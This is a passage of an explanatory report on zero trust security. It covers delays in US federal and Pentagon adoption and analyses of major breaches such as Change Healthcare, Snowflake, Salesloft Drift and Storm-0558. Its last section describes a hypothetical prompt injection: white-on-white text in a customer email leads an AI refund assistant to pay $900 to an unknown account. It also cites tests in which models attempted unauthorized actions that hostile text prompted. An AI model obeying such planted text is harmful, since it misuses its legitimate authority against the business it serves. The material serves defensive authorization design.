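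The guidance has run late too. In September 2025 the department expected to publish a revised strategy by January, according to Defense One's *Pentagon preps for end-of-year, zero trust blitz*. By December it expected to publish in March 2026, and it does not seem to have done so since. The first two phases of the NSA's implementation guidelines, which set out the activities needed to reach the target level, were published on January 30, 2026, 39 months after the original strategy and 20 months before the deadline (NSA, 2026). Randy Resnick, the head of the Pentagon's zero trust office, had told components the previous autumn that it was "time to buy", and that they would need every remaining month for deliveries, construction and moving users across. Components that followed this advice had to choose products before the NSA published its guidelines.

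### Eleven plans

The department's components had to submit plans showing what they would buy, on what schedule, with what money, and which exceptions they wanted. DoD OIG, the department's Office of Inspector General, examined 11 of the 45 plans in its April 2025 audit and found that seven included every required element. The auditors chose the 11 to get a broad range of components, not at random, so the result doesn't mean that 64% of all plans were complete. The Army, Navy and Air Force plans all passed. The four failures came from smaller organizations, and each gave a different account of itself:

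- The Defense Media Activity, which runs the military's news and broadcasting services, did not know all the IT assets it had. It therefore couldn't say what it needed to buy.
- The Defense Finance and Accounting Service was waiting for the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides its network, to decide what a shared zero trust service would include. The published audit blacks out part of its explanation.
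- The National Guard Bureau believed that the Army and Air Force would cover its systems, because those systems sit on their networks. It submitted a plan 107 days late, with none of the required elements in it.
- The Defense Legal Services Agency was also waiting for DISA, and by late November 2024 it had submitted nothing. Its plan arrived on December 6.

The Pentagon's zero trust office judged the plans more favorably. Resnick said that it had evaluated 39 plans since October 2023 and approved all of them, according to GovCIO Media. The office treated the plans as first versions that it would refine each year, while the auditors checked them against the elements that Congress had written into law. But a component has little reason to hurry once its plan is approved, and it took an outside auditor to point out that some of the approved plans may have lacked schedules and budgets. GAO later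 found gaps in individual programs too, reporting in June 2025 that four of 24 Defense Department business systems it reviewed had no plan for meeting the zero trust deadline.

### The reasons behind the delay

Officials at the civilian agencies gave GAO many reasons for the gaps in their plans, including limited staffing and funding. For the device inventories, they cited technical problems, scarce resources and competing priorities. These explanations are plausible but also convenient, since officials rarely tell auditors they had enough money. They also don't explain why one agency finished and another didn't. Size alone doesn't explain the difference either, because Veterans Affairs is one of the largest departments in the government and its plan met the guidance.

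Divided responsibility explains more, including three of the Pentagon's four failed plans. In each case a small organization depended on a larger one for its network and either waited for it or assumed it would do the work. Resnick's office had told the finance service that using another agency's product did not excuse it from having its own plan. HHS has the same problem within one department, and Guidehouse describes it across the government, where sub-agencies follow different rules and buy different products. Veterans Affairs, by contrast, runs most of its technology through one central office with its own budget, which may partly explain why its plan was complete.

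Another obstacle was not knowing what was on the network. The Defense Media Activity is the clearest case, but the civilian departments that hadn't identified their actors and the seven agencies with no device inventory were in much the same position. A shortage of staff can cause this, so the explanations overlap. Still, more money for zero trust products would not have helped the Defense Media Activity, because it didn't yet know which products it needed.

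Old systems slow down even organizations that have done their planning. The Pentagon, for example, has had trouble with identity. In February 2025 Kipe named two major gaps: a common system for managing identities and permissions, and data tagging, or labeling files by sensitivity so that a policy engine can treat them differently. Kipe called it "optimistic but reasonable" to expect both by the end of September 2025. In November 2026 DISA was still looking for a company to build a prototype of its next identity system, due by September 2027 (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*).

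The department already has an identity system, but DISA's notice to vendors lists its faults. User directories are fragmented. The part that lets people work across the military services has "severe latency". The old authorization models can't account for changes in a user's attributes. NIST's fourth tenet requires the ability to do so, so a component could install every gateway it plans to buy and still be unable to make the decisions that zero trust calls for. DISA describes the identity system as the critical first layer of the whole architecture, and it is due in the same month as everything that depends on it.

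Part of that delay was a choice. Congress had required the department to make the identity system a formal acquisition program, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, reported for fiscal 2024 that the department was seeking a waiver. Until 2026, staff also requested access to systems on a decades-old paper-based form. DoW CIO's *Automated Workflow for System Access* (2026) says an automated process will replace it. (DoW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) An organization that grants access by paper form can't easily reconsider that access for each request, so people who receive broad access at the start tend to keep it.

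On some equipment, the checks themselves can do damage. According to the Inspector General's audit, for example, continuous verification could delay the release of a munition and make the mission fail. Resnick pointed out in December 2025 that shutting down a pump or a power supply to stop an attacker may do what the attacker wanted. The risk of such damage is a better reason for delay than most, and the department has kept at least one related promise. It told the Inspector General that guidance for operational technology would be ready by December 2025, and published it that November.

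Finally, zero trust needs trained people to run it. Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*, reports a speech in which DISA's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, asked whether anybody in the audience had operated a zero trust environment. Stanton listed the gateways, firewalls and segmentation rules that someone has to configure, and said that giving all this to a military command without training its staff, and expecting it to work, is "a dream". Stanton also wants the department to standardize its architecture, because automating network changes is dangerous when nobody can predict what else a change will break.

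Late or missing guidance made some of these problems worse. Several agencies told GAO that a lack of guidance had slowed their work on network security and data protection. OMB did not update its device inventory requirements for fiscal 2026, which GAO says left agencies without a clear reason to prioritize that work. The Secret Service wrote a zero trust plan with four milestones before the federal guidance came out, and GAO (2022) found that it hadn't revised the plan afterwards. Late guidance gave agencies an excuse to wait and meant that those that started early risked having to redo their plans.

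Mandates helped, but less than the long wait for them might suggest. The orders of 2021 and 2022 produced plans at nearly every agency, which is more than the Jericho Forum managed in its first decade, but they could not produce an inventory or a modern identity system on the same schedule. The deadlines were also weaker than they looked. Almost two years after the M-22-09 deadline, GAO's auditors found that 17 agencies still had planning to finish. The Pentagon set its 2027 deadline in its own strategy, so it could presumably change the date.

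### What the faster agencies did

DISA built the controls once and offered them to others. Its service, Thunderdome, covered 85 of the 91 target-level activities by January 2025 and passed 152 zero trust exercises that April, according to GovCIO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms* for the exercise result. A small agency that moves onto Thunderdome can gain dozens of activities at once instead of buying and testing products for each. This is the best reason to think the Pentagon's pace could have risen steeply after February 2025, though passing the exercises shows only that the design works, not how many of the department's users it covers.

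Clearer responsibility also helped. Jeanette Duncan, the chief information officer of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, said that "not everybody moved out at the same rate that we did", MeriTalk reported. Duncan credited two recent changes with helping the rest catch up. The department gave one organization the job of handling network access for people without a military smart card, such as retirees and new recruits. It also allowed DISA to speed up the move to zero trust for all the agencies outside the military services and combatant commands. Both changes moved a decision from many small organizations to one. This is Duncan's account of an agency Duncan helps to run, but it fits the reasons the Inspector General heard from the agencies that failed.

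Duncan's agency handles about 1.4 million separate logons and was under budget pressure, so it also dropped some older tools and consolidated on others. Even so, Duncan expects a hybrid of old and new for some time, because not every agency is in the cloud. The Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* describes an eight-hour review at which the Air Force chose to concentrate on the activities it considered most valuable, including very fine-grained segmentation.

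A shared service also has limits, as the Defense Media Activity found. After the Inspector General told it to complete its plan, it tried unsuccessfully to get resources for Thunderdome from DISA. It then asked the department's chief information officer to help it write a plan that included how much money it needed.

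## Why did attackers still get in?

In the best-documented large breaches since 2023, attackers could usually get in without breaking a security control. Some found a system the control didn't cover. Others obtained a credential the control accepts by design, or the means to create their own.

A company that requires MFA but leaves one server without it has a coverage failure, which is a failure to adopt zero trust fully. Stolen tokens and compromised identity systems are limits of the design, so an organization that finished its rollout would still face them. If a thief presents a valid access token, the gateway is working as intended when it lets the request through. A compromised identity system is worse, because every policy decision point relies on that system to establish who is making a request.

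A government review board examined at length one of the breaches below, the theft of a Microsoft signing key. Most of what is public about the others comes from the victims, their suppliers and the investigators they hired. Some of these sources faced lawsuits or had customers to reassure, which may have affected what they disclosed.

### Change Healthcare's unprotected portal

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. On February 12, 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter one of its portals for remote access to work desktops. The portal did not require a second proof of identity. Andrew Witty, chief executive of Change's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, gave Congress this account in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024). The intruders moved to other systems in the network and copied data. Nine days after getting in, they launched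 ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them.

UnitedHealth Group's *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty* adds that the intruders gained higher privileges and reached Change's Active Directory server, which manages accounts across the company. Anyone who controls that server can generally grant themselves access to whatever relies on it. The breach began as a coverage failure, but within nine days the intruders were also inside the identity system.

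Witty approved a ransom of $22 million, CyberScoop reported. The number of people affected eventually reached about 192.7 million, more than half the US population, according to HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*. By mid-May 2024, UnitedHealth had advanced roughly $7 billion to hospitals, clinics and other providers whose income the attack had interrupted.

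A lack of staff, money, policy or knowledge doesn't explain the missing control well in this case. UnitedHealth had about 1,300 security staff and spent about $300 million a year on security. Its policy already required MFA on internet-facing systems. Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) reported that Change's own experts had published articles in 2022 urging health companies to adopt such measures.

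But UnitedHealth had acquired the server when it bought Change in October 2022, and sixteen months later the server still lacked MFA. Senators asked whether the server had violated the policy or whether the policy exempted older servers. The company replied that the policy required MFA and that a team was working to bring this server up to standard, which doesn't quite answer the question. In practice the server was exempt, whether or not anyone had written that down.

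It is also unclear whether UnitedHealth knew the server lacked MFA. Witty told senators he wasn't aware of any audit that had flagged it. In October 2024, Senator Wyden, who chaired the Finance Committee, was still asking whether auditors had ever reviewed the server (Wyden, 2024). If they had, UnitedHealth tolerated a known gap; otherwise, it had the same problem as the federal agencies that couldn't list their own devices, and a stricter MFA policy would not have helped.

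### Microsoft's old test environment

Microsoft sells zero trust products and helped NIST build its example systems, so a shortage of expertise can't explain its breach. On January 12, 2024, Microsoft (2024) detected intruders in its corporate email. It attributed the attack to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how the group got from a test account to executives' mailboxes:

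1. In late November 2023 the group tried a few common passwords against a limited number of accounts, a technique called password spraying. It kept the number of attempts low and routed them through home internet connections, so that they blended in with ordinary logins.
2. One password worked. The account belonged to an old test tenant (a separate area within a cloud service) and didn't have MFA.
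3. From there the group took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
4. It created more applications of its own, plus a new user account to approve their access.
5. It used the old test application to grant the new ones a role that opens mailboxes across the company's email system.

MFA would probably have stopped the group at the test account, but it would not have protected the application, a non-human identity with no phone to receive a code. The missing control there was least privilege, since it is hard to see why a test application needed so much power over the corporate environment.

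Both gaps seem to come from the age of the systems. Microsoft said that if the same team set up the tenant today, mandatory policy would ensure it had MFA. But a rule that applies at setup doesn't cover systems set up years earlier. After the breach, Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to old systems immediately, "even when these changes might cause disruption to existing business processes". That suggests it had left the old systems alone partly for fear of disruption.

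Midnight Blizzard read email from what Microsoft called a very small percentage of its corporate accounts, but these included accounts of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. At first the group was looking for what Microsoft knew about it. It also found passwords and other secrets that customers had emailed to Microsoft. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen email to get into some source code repositories and internal systems.

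### Snowflake's optional control

Snowflake stores and analyzes other companies' data in the cloud. From at least April 2024, a criminal group used stolen passwords to log in to its customers' accounts, downloaded their data and demanded money. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, investigated and said the group had entered the accounts of over 100 customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Santander and Ticketmaster were among the victims. About 165 organizations may have been exposed, according to iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments*, though some headlines reported 165 victims.

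The passwords came from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from an infected computer. The Stack's *Mandiant confirms 165 Snowflake breach victims* quotes Mandiant's finding that at least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had previously exposed credentials. The oldest exposure dated from November 2020, so at least one password went unchanged for more than three years after it was exposed. The affected accounts also lacked MFA and lists of approved network addresses, either of which could have blocked someone with a stolen password.

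The attackers had stolen valid passwords, but those alone would not have let them into accounts protected by MFA. Snowflake offered MFA to every customer but did not require it. Mandiant found no breach of Snowflake's own systems, so the company could fairly say that its customers had not turned MFA on. The customers could reply that a firm holding so much sensitive data should have made it compulsory.

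The same divided responsibility left several small Pentagon agencies without complete zero trust plans. After the thefts, Snowflake said it was developing a plan to require stronger controls such as MFA. A supplier that makes a control mandatory can put it in place for all its customers at once, without relying on each one to act on a public warning.

### What 99% coverage is worth

These three breaches began at systems or accounts that lacked a control that was in use, or available, elsewhere. Percentages tend not to show how much such gaps help an attacker.

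Suppose a company protects 99% of its 1,000 accounts with MFA, leaving 10 unprotected. An attacker buys stolen passwords for 50 different accounts. Each of those accounts has a 99% chance of being protected, so the chance that all 50 are protected is roughly 0.99^50, or about 60%. The attacker therefore has about a 40% chance of holding at least one password that works without a second factor.

| Accounts under MFA | Unprotected accounts | Chance that 50 stolen passwords include an unprotected account |
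|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | over 99% |
| 99% | 10 | 40% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 5% |

Raising coverage from 90% to 99% protects nine-tenths of the remaining accounts but only cuts the attacker's chance of getting in from near certainty to 40%. Most of the benefit comes after a project manager would be tempted to report the rollout complete. At 99% coverage, the attacker's chance also rises with the number of stolen passwords, passing one half with 67 and reaching about 89% with 200.

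The calculation makes several assumptions:

- **The stolen passwords are a random sample of the accounts.** They probably aren't. An old account that nobody maintains is more likely to have both a stale password and no MFA, which raises the risk. On the other hand, infostealers collect passwords that people actually use, so an abandoned account may never turn up in their haul.
- **Every stolen password still works.** Regular password changes would make some of the 50 useless. The Snowflake thefts suggest that many companies don't change passwords even after an infection.
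- **MFA always stops someone who has only the password.** Forms that don't resist phishing are weaker than that.
- **The attacker can find the unprotected accounts.** This takes only a login attempt with each password, though a watchful security team might notice 50 of them.

The 40% is also only the chance of getting in. The damage depends on what the unprotected account can reach. If all 10 such accounts could reach nothing sensitive, the company could live with the risk. At Microsoft, attackers got from a single test account to the email of senior executives. A company that can't add MFA to its last few accounts can still restrict what they reach, which may be easier than modernizing them.

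### Stolen tokens from a sales chatbot

Full MFA coverage would not have prevented the next theft. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams. Many customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce databases, which hold sales contacts and support records. A customer approves the connection once, and Drift receives an access token that it uses whenever it needs data.

Between August 8 and at least August 18, 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce customers, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. One of its analysts told CyberScoop that over 700 organizations were potentially affected. The theft depended on the access that customers had given Drift's AI, not on the AI itself.

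Because the tokens were valid, the thieves could get into Salesforce without a password or a code. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) notes that such access can be persistent. The thieves then searched the exported data for more credentials, including passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake accounts. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Google's analysts concluded that collecting credentials was the main purpose. One set of stolen tokens could therefore lead to break-ins at systems that had no connection to Drift.

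This is a limit of the design because each request looked legitimate by itself, but the risk can be reduced. A token that works only from the supplier's own network addresses is useless to a thief elsewhere, and one with narrower permissions exposes fewer records. A policy engine that tracks normal behavior, as in NIST's HR example, might also have flagged the exports. However, software that routinely moves data between companies is harder to judge than a clerk, since a large transfer may be normal for it. A customer can set some of these limits only if its suppliers support them.

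Attackers usually seem to get in by compromising identities. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, which covers the second half of 2025, attributes 83% of the compromises it examined to identity compromise. That category includes both the use of compromised passwords, which MFA would have stopped, and the use of compromised tokens, which it wouldn't have, so the figure doesn't show how many of these compromises better MFA coverage could prevent.

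### The key that could sign for anyone

In the spring of 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior US officials without logging in as any of them. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major incidents, counted 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals among the victims in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). It found that the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

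After a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token signed with a secret cryptographic key, and the email service checks the signature. Anyone who has the signing key can produce a token for any user the key covers. The group had such a key and bypassed the login, so the strength of the victims' passwords and MFA made no difference.

The key should not have worked for government email, because Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts and kept separate keys for organizations. At customers' request, Microsoft provided a single place to look up valid keys of both types, but it did not adequately update the software that told them apart. The email service therefore accepted tokens for business and government accounts that were signed with a consumer key. With the key and this flaw, the group could open "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

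Microsoft had also meant to retire the key in March 2021. Its system for organizations replaced old keys automatically, but staff still replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. After that manual process contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. The responsible teams got no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. As with the test environment, Microsoft seems to have given more weight to a known risk of disruption than to a security risk that nobody could see.

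The board's review does not explain how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it published a post saying the key had probably leaked into a file saved when a system crashed, but it soon realized it had no evidence of such a file. It corrected the post six months later, after repeated questions from the board.

Microsoft also suspects a link between the key and an intrusion in 2021, though it has no specific evidence of one. It had bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and issued corporate credentials to an Affirmed engineer whose laptop the group had already compromised. The group captured a token from that laptop and used it to enter Microsoft's network as the engineer. Even if the intrusion had no connection to the key, Microsoft failed to check a device before trusting it, and the failure arose through an acquisition, as the gap at Change Healthcare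 did.

For the State Department, the theft exposed a limit of the design. Even if the department had checked every request, it could not have rejected a properly signed token that Microsoft's own service accepted. For Microsoft, the theft looks much more like a failure of adoption, because the company had automated key replacement in one system but not in the older one. The board found that other cloud providers maintained controls that Microsoft lacked, and concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Whether a breach counts against the design or its adoption can therefore depend on whose systems are being assessed.

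Under zero trust, an organization no longer trusts its network, but it still has to trust the system that verifies users. Google linked Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, the 2009 intrusion that preceded Google's own move to zero trust. According to the board, that group was already studying how companies build their login systems and where they keep the keys. An organization that moves from a guarded network to a single identity provider gains a check on every request, but it also gives such a group one very valuable target.

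### Cloud One

Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, reported for Reuters on November 27 that intruders had entered the Air Force's main cloud platform. The platform hosts applications for operations, personnel, logistics and maintenance. The breach was discovered within the previous month, during work on a system upgrade, according to Holt (2026), in *Hackers reportedly infiltrated the Air Force's cloud systems*.

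Little else is established. ThreatRoundup's *Air Force's Cloud One Breached, Joining a Week of Federal Hacks* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that one source blamed an unidentified software flaw, that the breach has stalled software updates and the transfer of applications, and that the Air Force would not comment on the affected systems. Nobody has said publicly who did it, how far they got or whether any data left the platform.

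It is too early to use the Cloud One breach as evidence about zero trust, even though some coverage has tied it to the Pentagon's 2027 deadline. A flaw in exposed software can let an intruder in without any credential, so if the source is right, zero trust should be judged by whether segmentation then kept the intruder away from the other applications. If it did, Cloud One may turn out to be a success for zero trust despite the breach, but if one flaw opened the whole platform, it would be a serious failure.

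### Attacks that the controls stopped or limited

Failed attacks rarely lead to public inquiries, so a list of famous breaches is a poor guide to how often controls work. Suppose 1,000 attackers try stolen passwords against various companies and MFA stops 990 of them. The other 10 lead to hearings, lawsuits and reviews, which all describe a missing or inadequate control and don't mention the 990 failed attempts.

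Companies publish some figures on failed attacks, but they are hard to use. Witty testified that UnitedHealth repels an attempted intrusion every 70 seconds, or more than 450,000 a year. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* said the exact nature of those attempts wasn't clear. If automated password guesses count as attempted intrusions, the total mostly measures how much junk traffic a large company receives.

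The breaches themselves provide better evidence. Witty said there had never been any sign that the attack on Change Healthcare spread to the rest of UnitedHealth. Staff cut the connections to Change's data centers once the ransomware appeared, an emergency form of segmentation. This came too late to protect the data, which the criminals had finished copying the day before. But the criminals had already been inside for nine days and apparently hadn't reached the parent company. The unfinished merger of the two companies' systems, which had left the portal without MFA, may also have helped keep them out. They may equally have had no interest in going further, and the claim of containment comes from the company itself.

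There is much less sign of segmentation inside Change. The ransomware hit many of its systems, and a senator asked why the backup infrastructure hadn't been separate from the rest. The company answered mainly by describing its duplicate servers and data centers, which protect against a machine failing but not against an intruder who can reach both copies. It did have usable backups from before the attack, and it restored services from them in a newly built environment.

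The Storm-0558 case offers stronger evidence, this time for monitoring. The State Department had written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", based on a log of mailbox access. The alert went off in June 2023. The activity could have been normal, and the alert had produced false alarms before, but State's analysts investigated and called Microsoft, which had noticed nothing. State could see that log only because it paid for a premium license.

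Once Microsoft invalidated the stolen key, the group almost immediately tried phishing and other methods to get back into the same mailboxes. This suggests that it had no other way in, and that it had lost something valuable because State detected the intrusion.

Early claims of containment deserve some caution, however. In January 2024, Microsoft said it had no evidence that Midnight Blizzard had accessed its source code, but by March it had found such evidence. Microsoft still said in March that it had found no compromise of customer-facing systems, but its investigation was ongoing.

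Undetected breaches skew the record in the opposite direction. The State Department was the first of Storm-0558's victims to discover the intrusion, through an alert it had built itself, and most of the others could learn of it only from Microsoft. Without that alert, the group might have gone on reading mail for months, and nobody would have counted a breach. Failed attacks are surely far more common than undetected breaches, but the undetected breaches may do more damage.

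A fair test would compare organizations that faced the same attacker with and without a particular control. The Snowflake thefts come closest, because one group tried stolen passwords against many customers of a single service and got into accounts that lacked MFA. This is consistent with MFA stopping the group elsewhere, but the published figures cover only the accounts it entered. Measuring how much MFA helped would also require knowing how many of the stolen passwords belonged to accounts that had it.

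## What changes when the requester is an AI agent?

The thieves in the Drift case had to steal access tokens before they could export data. An attacker may not have to steal anything to misuse an AI agent, because text that the agent reads can redirect it while its credentials stay valid. An agent can also exceed its task with no attacker involved. An organization still has to check an agent's identity, since otherwise any program could pose as the agent, but confirming it reveals little about whether anyone wanted a particular action.

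Suppose an online shop gives an AI assistant access to its customer service mailbox, its order records and a tool that issues refunds. A supervisor tells the assistant to settle the morning's complaints. One email is about a $40 kettle that arrived cracked. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, someone has added a paragraph that imitates a note from the shop's finance department. According to the note, the customer is owed $900, payable to a bank account the shop has never dealt with. The assistant treats the note as part of its instructions and requests the refund.

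### Every ordinary check passes

The request reaches a gateway in front of the payment system, which applies the kinds of checks that NIST's standard describes:

| What the gateway checks | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Identity | A valid credential that belongs to the assistant |
| Machine | A company server with current updates |
| Connection | Encrypted, from an approved address |
| Permission | The assistant may issue refunds |
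| Circumstances | Working hours, and a normal number of refunds so far |

All five pass, and the shop loses $900. Li and colleagues call this a "hijacked authorized agent". The assistant passes authentication and authorization because its credentials and permissions are real. Software that looks for unusual behavior may find nothing, because issuing refunds is the assistant's job. Investigators may also have trouble afterwards. Enterprise Security Tech, summarizing official guidance, reports that a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments while its audit log entries look legitimate.

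A narrower check would look at the values in the request. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates two decisions that developers often treat as one, which are what tools an agent can call and whether a particular call, with its amount and destination, is allowed. The shop made only the first decision. If it also required refunds to go to the card that paid for the order, the gateway would refuse the $900 payment. A rule that no refund can exceed the price of the order would also stop it, and a check for repeats would prevent the assistant from refunding the same kettle twice. The rules and card details have to come from records that the model can't change, because otherwise hostile text could alter the rule as easily as the request.

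Developers have to add such checks themselves. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents (LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit) and found that none of them checked by default whether the values in a call were authorized. In a test with a simulated merchant account, LangChain's default settings let a call redirect the merchant's payouts to an attacker. These findings don't show how many companies have left the defaults unchanged.

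### Borrowed permissions

The $900 request could succeed only because the assistant had permission to pay a stranger's account. People often delegate such permissions to the agents that work for them. If the supervisor can refund up to $5,000 to any account, edit customers' addresses and open staff files, an assistant running on the supervisor's login can too. But to settle the complaints, the assistant only needs to read one mailbox, look up orders and refund the original card.

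Li and colleagues describe the same excess on shared supercomputers, where a researcher who works on three projects gives an agent access to the data of all three, even for a task that involves only one. The researcher always had that access, but most employees leave most of their permissions unused, out of habit or fear of losing their jobs. A company can't count on habit or fear to restrain software.

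Tokens were supposed to limit delegation, but the usual kind does so crudely. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a developer who applies the OAuth standard to agents unchanged ends up with an agent that either reuses the user's own token or holds a broad, permanent key. Both make it hard to tell afterwards who did what. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a token that names both the user and the agent. This makes it clear who did what, but doesn't by itself reduce what the agent can do.

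In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that more detailed permissions won't solve the problem either. An OAuth permission covers a type of action, such as making transfers, so it can't express "transfer $100 to Bob". When they simulated calls that kept the type of action but changed the amount or the recipient, every call passed a check based on action type.

Spending caps help less than they seem to. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a $500 limit doesn't mean an agent may pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. Under a $100 cap at the shop, an agent that followed the hidden note could still spend $60 more than the kettle cost. An OAuth extension lets a token specify the exact amount and recipient, but then every call needs its own approval. Some amounts also can't be written into a permission in advance because they don't exist yet when the user gives the instruction,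 as when the supervisor asks the assistant to refund the difference between what a customer paid and today's sale price.

### How text becomes an instruction

The hidden note in the kettle email is an example of prompt injection. Many security professionals compare it to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command.

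David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in the centre's December 2025 piece *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why this remedy isn't available for language models. A model receives the supervisor's instruction and the customer's email as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Developers can make attacks harder by labeling outside text or training a model to give it less weight, but David C thinks it's quite possible that nothing will ever prevent these attacks completely.

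Models vary greatly in how easily hostile text can lead them to attempt an unauthorized action. Mellafe Zuvic reports tests of 27 models in which the text presented such an action as necessary for the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, which a company might choose for handling high volumes of email, attempted the action in 60% of trials on average. The average for 15 flagship models was 19%, and at least one never attempted it. The wording of the hostile text also affected the results. GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28% of trials when the text was crude and in every trial when it fitted the task. The tests measured attempts in a test environment rather than actual thefts, and the models date from mid-2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

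The underlying security problem is older than language models, and Hardy, who first described it, called it the confused deputy. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) defines it as a case where a less privileged component causes a more privileged one to misuse its legitimate authority. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example with no hidden text. An employee who isn't allowed to see salary records asks an agent to show everyone's pay, and the agent answers because it has access to the HR database for administrative work. Both the employee and the agent are genuine, but the system checked only the agent's permissions. It can correct this error by checking the employee's as well.

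The kettle email has the same structure, since the sender can't issue refunds and gets the assistant to do it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the general case: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." But the salary remedy is harder to apply here because the payment system receives a request from an assistant acting for a supervisor, and nothing in the request shows that a stranger's email determined the amount.

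David C relays a simple rule for such cases, that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes text from that party. The assistant would then lose its refund tool whenever it opened a customer's email. This would prevent the theft, but it would also stop the assistant from doing most of the work the shop wanted done. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. A company that uses one therefore has to limit the damage that confusion can do, since it can't repair the flaw as a programmer could in an ordinary program.

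### When agents pass work to other agents

The shop might try to reduce the risk by splitting the job among three agents. One reads and summarizes the emails, another decides what each customer is owed, and a third makes the payments. Only the third can issue refunds, which looks like good segmentation.

The reading agent's summary includes the $900 and the supposed approval from finance. The deciding agent accepts both and sends a payment request. The paying agent never sees the white text, only an ordinary, properly authenticated request from another agent in the same company. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that each handover can compress or lose context, until an authenticated action has little connection to what the user authorized.

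It is then unclear who authorized the $900. The supervisor authorized the assistant to settle complaints, but the deciding agent set the amount, using a claim from the email. Each log entry may be accurate, yet no person approved a $900 payment.

*Delegation Without Trust* proposes that every handover should be cryptographically traceable to permission from a human. This would stop an agent from inventing authority, but it wouldn't stop this refund, which correctly traces back to the supervisor. Surapani and colleagues therefore distinguish a record of who lent authority to whom from a record of where each piece of information came from. The mailbox belongs in both, because the agents have permission to read it and it contains text that strangers write. An investigator would need the record of where information came from to discover that the stranger's text led to the payment.

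Chains also create a timing problem. Suppose the security team discovers that someone has compromised the reading agent and shuts it down. The other two agents still have valid credentials and a queue of requests based on its summaries. Khan and Syed (2026) point out in *Agent-ZTA* that a system that checks only the immediate requester could let those requests through. To stop them, the gateway would have to track which agents had handled the work and check whether any had since been found to be compromised.

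Existing standards don't handle delegation between agents well. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) says OAuth was "never designed to handle efficiently" agents that delegate to other agents. *AI Identity* says that there is no standard format for recording a chain of delegation, and that NIST's agent identity project regards this as a barrier to adoption by companies.

### Speed and volume

Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, note that agents work at machine speed and that their number can grow or shrink instantly. The speed helps an attacker as much as it helps the shop. If a model acts on only one hostile email in 100 and an attacker sends 300, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This treats the attempts as independent, which overstates the attacker's chances if all 300 emails are identical, but varying the wording is easy. A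 human clerk might also fall for one trick in 100, but would take days to read 300 emails and would probably become suspicious.

Human approval, the obvious safeguard, doesn't scale. A supervisor who spent 15 seconds on each of 2,000 refunds would need more than eight hours. Sharma and colleagues expect users who face a stream of low-level requests to turn on automatic approval, after which no one would review those requests. If the shop sent only the larger refunds to a human, an attacker who guessed the threshold would stay below it and could still take $40,000 through 1,000 fraudulent refunds of $40.

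A daily limit on total refunds would contain that loss. But the limit has to be high enough to cover legitimate refunds on the busiest days, such as those in the week after Christmas, so an attacker could steal a lot on a quiet day without reaching it. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of permitted actions among the main unsolved problems for agents. The problem extends beyond money, since an agent that may read customer records and send email could send those records to anyone.

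### No fixed list of actions

Companies gave software its own accounts long before AI agents existed. A conventional refund program might run every night, read a list of parcels the warehouse has scanned as returned, and refund each one. Its code specifies its actions, so an administrator can permit those and block everything else.

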